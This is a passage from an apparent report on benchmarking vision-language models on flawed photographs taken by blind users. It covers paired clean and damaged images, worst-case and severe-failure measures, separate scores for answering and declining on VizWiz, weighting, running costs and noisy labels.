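The labels may also need checking. Garg and colleagues found that agreement between two crowd workers was a good way to identify blur and bad framing but not rotation, so two researchers relabelled every photograph for rotation, using a cut-off of 45 degrees. They warn that language models used as judges can be too lenient about small errors, such as Coke Zero in place of Diet Coke. An automatic judge could therefore hide mistakes that blur causes.

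### Paired versions and a run without images

A suite can also run the same questions on clean and damaged copies of each image. This takes fewer questions than two separate tests to measure the loss equally precisely, because only the answers that change add noise. If blur turns 8% of the answers from right to wrong and 3% from wrong to right, the score falls by 5 points. With 869 questions, the sampling error on that loss is about 1.1 points, compared with about 1.8 for two separate sets of 869 questions with similar scores.

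The benchmark should require reading. When Rosenfeld and colleagues tilted pictures by 30 degrees, Qwen2.5-VL-7B changed its answer for 26% of the pictures in a test of scanned documents and 23% in a test of text in photographs, but only 14% on SEED-Bench. They also found that the stability of small open models' answers helps predict which questions larger commercial models will get right. A suite could therefore use a cheap model to find the fragile questions before paying for an expensive one.

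Running every setting takes a lot of computation. Saxena and colleagues used 135 settings for each model and benchmark, including the clean images and the run without images. Even with a fifth of the questions, each model had to produce about 189,000 answers. Artificially damaged images also lack many of the flaws in real photographs, so they can supplement blind people's photographs but can't replace them.

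Running a benchmark without images takes one extra pass over the questions and shows the visual gain, which is how much the images raise the score. That gain limits how much image damage can lower the score, and averaging across benchmarks can hide this limit. If Qwen3-VL-4B lost 30% of its visual gain, its score would fall by about 14.5 points on MMBench and 2.1 on MMMU-Pro, but the average drop of 8.3 points describes neither benchmark.

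### Worst cases and severe failures

Saxena and colleagues warn that average accuracy can hide failures on particular kinds of damage, so they also report two other measures. The worst-case drop is the largest loss across all 133 kinds and strengths of damage. The severe-failure rate is the share of those settings in which a model loses more than a tenth of its clean accuracy. For a model that scores 88.4% on clean images, a severe failure is a loss of more than 8.84 points.

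The next table uses their MMBench results. The averages over all settings follow from their published figures.

| | Qwen3-VL-4B | Molmo2-4B | InternVL3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 88.4% | 88.5% | 86.3% |
| Average over 133 settings | 86.5% | 86.1% | 82.8% |
| Worst-case drop | 26.3 points | 33.1 points | 30.5 points |
| Worst drop at mild strength | 7.0 points | 7.4 points | 10.8 points |
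| Severe failures | 5 of 133 | 6 of 133 | 13 of 133 |

Qwen3-VL-4B and Molmo2-4B are nearly tied on clean images and less than half a point apart on average, but their worst cases differ by nearly 7 points. The worst case matters to blind users only if it resembles their photographs. The largest drops in this study came from enlarging the pictures, which may also have cropped them. A test suite for blind users' photographs should take the worst case over blur, rotation, bad framing and poor light.

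The largest drop across many settings is also partly due to chance. On Saxena and colleagues' MMMU-Pro sample, chance typically moves a model's score by about 1.2 points. If none of the 133 settings did harm and their errors were independent, the worst would still show a loss of about 3 points. Molmo2-4B's worst-case drop there was 5.6 points, so a good part of it may be noise.

The product photographs have the same problem. GPT-4.1 beat Gemini 2.5 Flash on flawed photographs overall. But GPT-4.1's worst group was photographs that were both blurred and rotated, where it named 43 of 75 products. Gemini's worst group was photographs with rarer combinations of flaws, where it named 45 of 75. Ranking the models by their worst group would put Gemini first by only two photographs. Test suites should therefore set a minimum group size and report the margin of error with every worst-case score.

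### Separate scores for answering and declining

For VizWiz, a test suite should report at least the accuracy on answerable questions and the share of unanswerable questions the model declined, because the overall score combines them. It would also help to report how often the model refused answerable questions, since it may otherwise be unclear whether the model misread a label or didn't try to answer.

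Because the prompt strongly affects these rates, a suite could run VizWiz twice, with and without an instruction to decline unanswerable questions, and publish both prompts. It would also need a rule for recognising replies that decline without using the word "unanswerable".

### Weights taken from real use

Another remedy is to weight each group of photographs by how often users send such pictures, but the result depends on which users are counted. Blind people probably send only a small share of the pictures that a general assistant receives, so weights based on all its users would give their photographs little influence. Weights based on blind users would suit an application such as Be My AI but would be less useful to other buyers.

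Weighting by frequency also leaves out how much harm an error can do. In the survey by Garg and colleagues, 45% of respondents relied mostly on AI to read medicine labels. The team also cites an earlier study in which only 46% of 265 VizWiz photographs of medicine packages were legible. If medicines make up a small part of the test, a model could get many doses wrong and barely lower its frequency-weighted score.

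Publishing separate scores for clear and flawed photographs lets readers apply their own weights, so no single weighting has to be chosen. Someone who expects 30% of their photographs to be flawed can multiply the clear score by 0.7 and the flawed score by 0.3, then add the results.

### What the additions would cost to run

The next table estimates the extra answers that each model would have to produce for a small set of such tests.

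| Addition | Answers per model |
|---|---|
| All VizWiz validation questions, plain prompt | 4,319 |
| The same questions, with the instruction to decline | 4,319 |
| 1,000 questions from a reading test, clean images | 1,000 |
| The same 1,000 questions without images | 1,000 |
| The same 1,000 questions with four kinds of damage | 4,000 |
| Total | 14,638 |

VHELM's 2024 run used about 915,000 questions for 22 models, or roughly 41,600 per model, so these additions would cost about a third as much as that whole run. They would cost less for a suite that already runs VizWiz and a reading test. The table leaves out the human work of checking answers, which would likely cost more than running the models.

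### Objections to adding such tests

A suite can't cover every way in which users' pictures differ from benchmark pictures. Blur tests, for example, won't reveal a weakness in reading Braille. Zhang and colleagues argue that no evaluation can combine wide coverage, low cost and freedom from contamination (test questions that leaked into training data). These limits are a good reason not to treat a few robustness tests as proof that a model is safe to rely on, but a weaker reason to leave the tests out, because a suite can focus on differences that are common and harmful, and flawed photographs are both for blind users. Reporting each new score separately, instead of averaging it in, also keeps added tests from diluting the others.

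PaliGemma's high score on VizWiz and low win rate overall suggest that contamination is a more serious problem for VizWiz. A test suite with new, private photographs would solve this, but collecting them requires blind volunteers, their consent and another privacy review.

VizWiz's labels are also noisy. One validation item in the Hugging Face copy reads "Ok. There is another picture I hope it is a better one." The transcript contains no question, presumably because the user had asked it with an earlier photograph. Eight of ten crowd workers answered "unanswerable", and one copied a message from the screen, "cannot repair this computer automatically". That message may well be what the user needed, but a model that answers with it gets only a third of full credit.

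Other benchmarks besides VizWiz also contain noisy questions. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* cites a review that found invalid questions in widely used benchmarks, from 2% in one mathematics test to 42% in another. If a fifth of a test's questions were invalid and no model could get them right, a 10-point gap between two models on the valid questions would shrink to 8 points on the whole test, but their order would stay the same.

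The noise in VizWiz is worse than that, because exact matching seems to penalise fuller answers. The best fix is a smaller test set with checked answers, like the product photographs, plus some photographs that don't contain enough information to answer the question.

The last objection is that accuracy on a single photograph understates how well an application works, because users can retake a bad one. Retaking helps only when users know that the first answer was wrong. Suppose that two models each name 75 of 100 products correctly from the first photograph, that a second photograph succeeds as often as the first, and that users retake a photograph only when the model declines to answer.

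| After one retake, out of 100 products | Declines on 5 of its 25 failures | Declines on 20 of its 25 failures |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 79 | 90 |
| Wrong, and the user doesn't know | 21 | 6 |
| Still no answer | 0 | 4 |

Both models have the same accuracy on single photographs, but retaking a photograph barely helps users of the first one. Because users can retake photographs, there is reason to measure whether a model declines to answer as well as how accurate it is.

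The example is also optimistic about the second photograph. Someone who can't tell why the first one failed may repeat the mistake, and only six of the 86 people in the survey felt very or extremely confident that they would know why. The VizWiz user who hoped for "a better one" still got "unanswerable" from eight of the ten workers. A benchmark could measure how often another attempt succeeds by including several photographs of the same object, as WildDoc does for pages.
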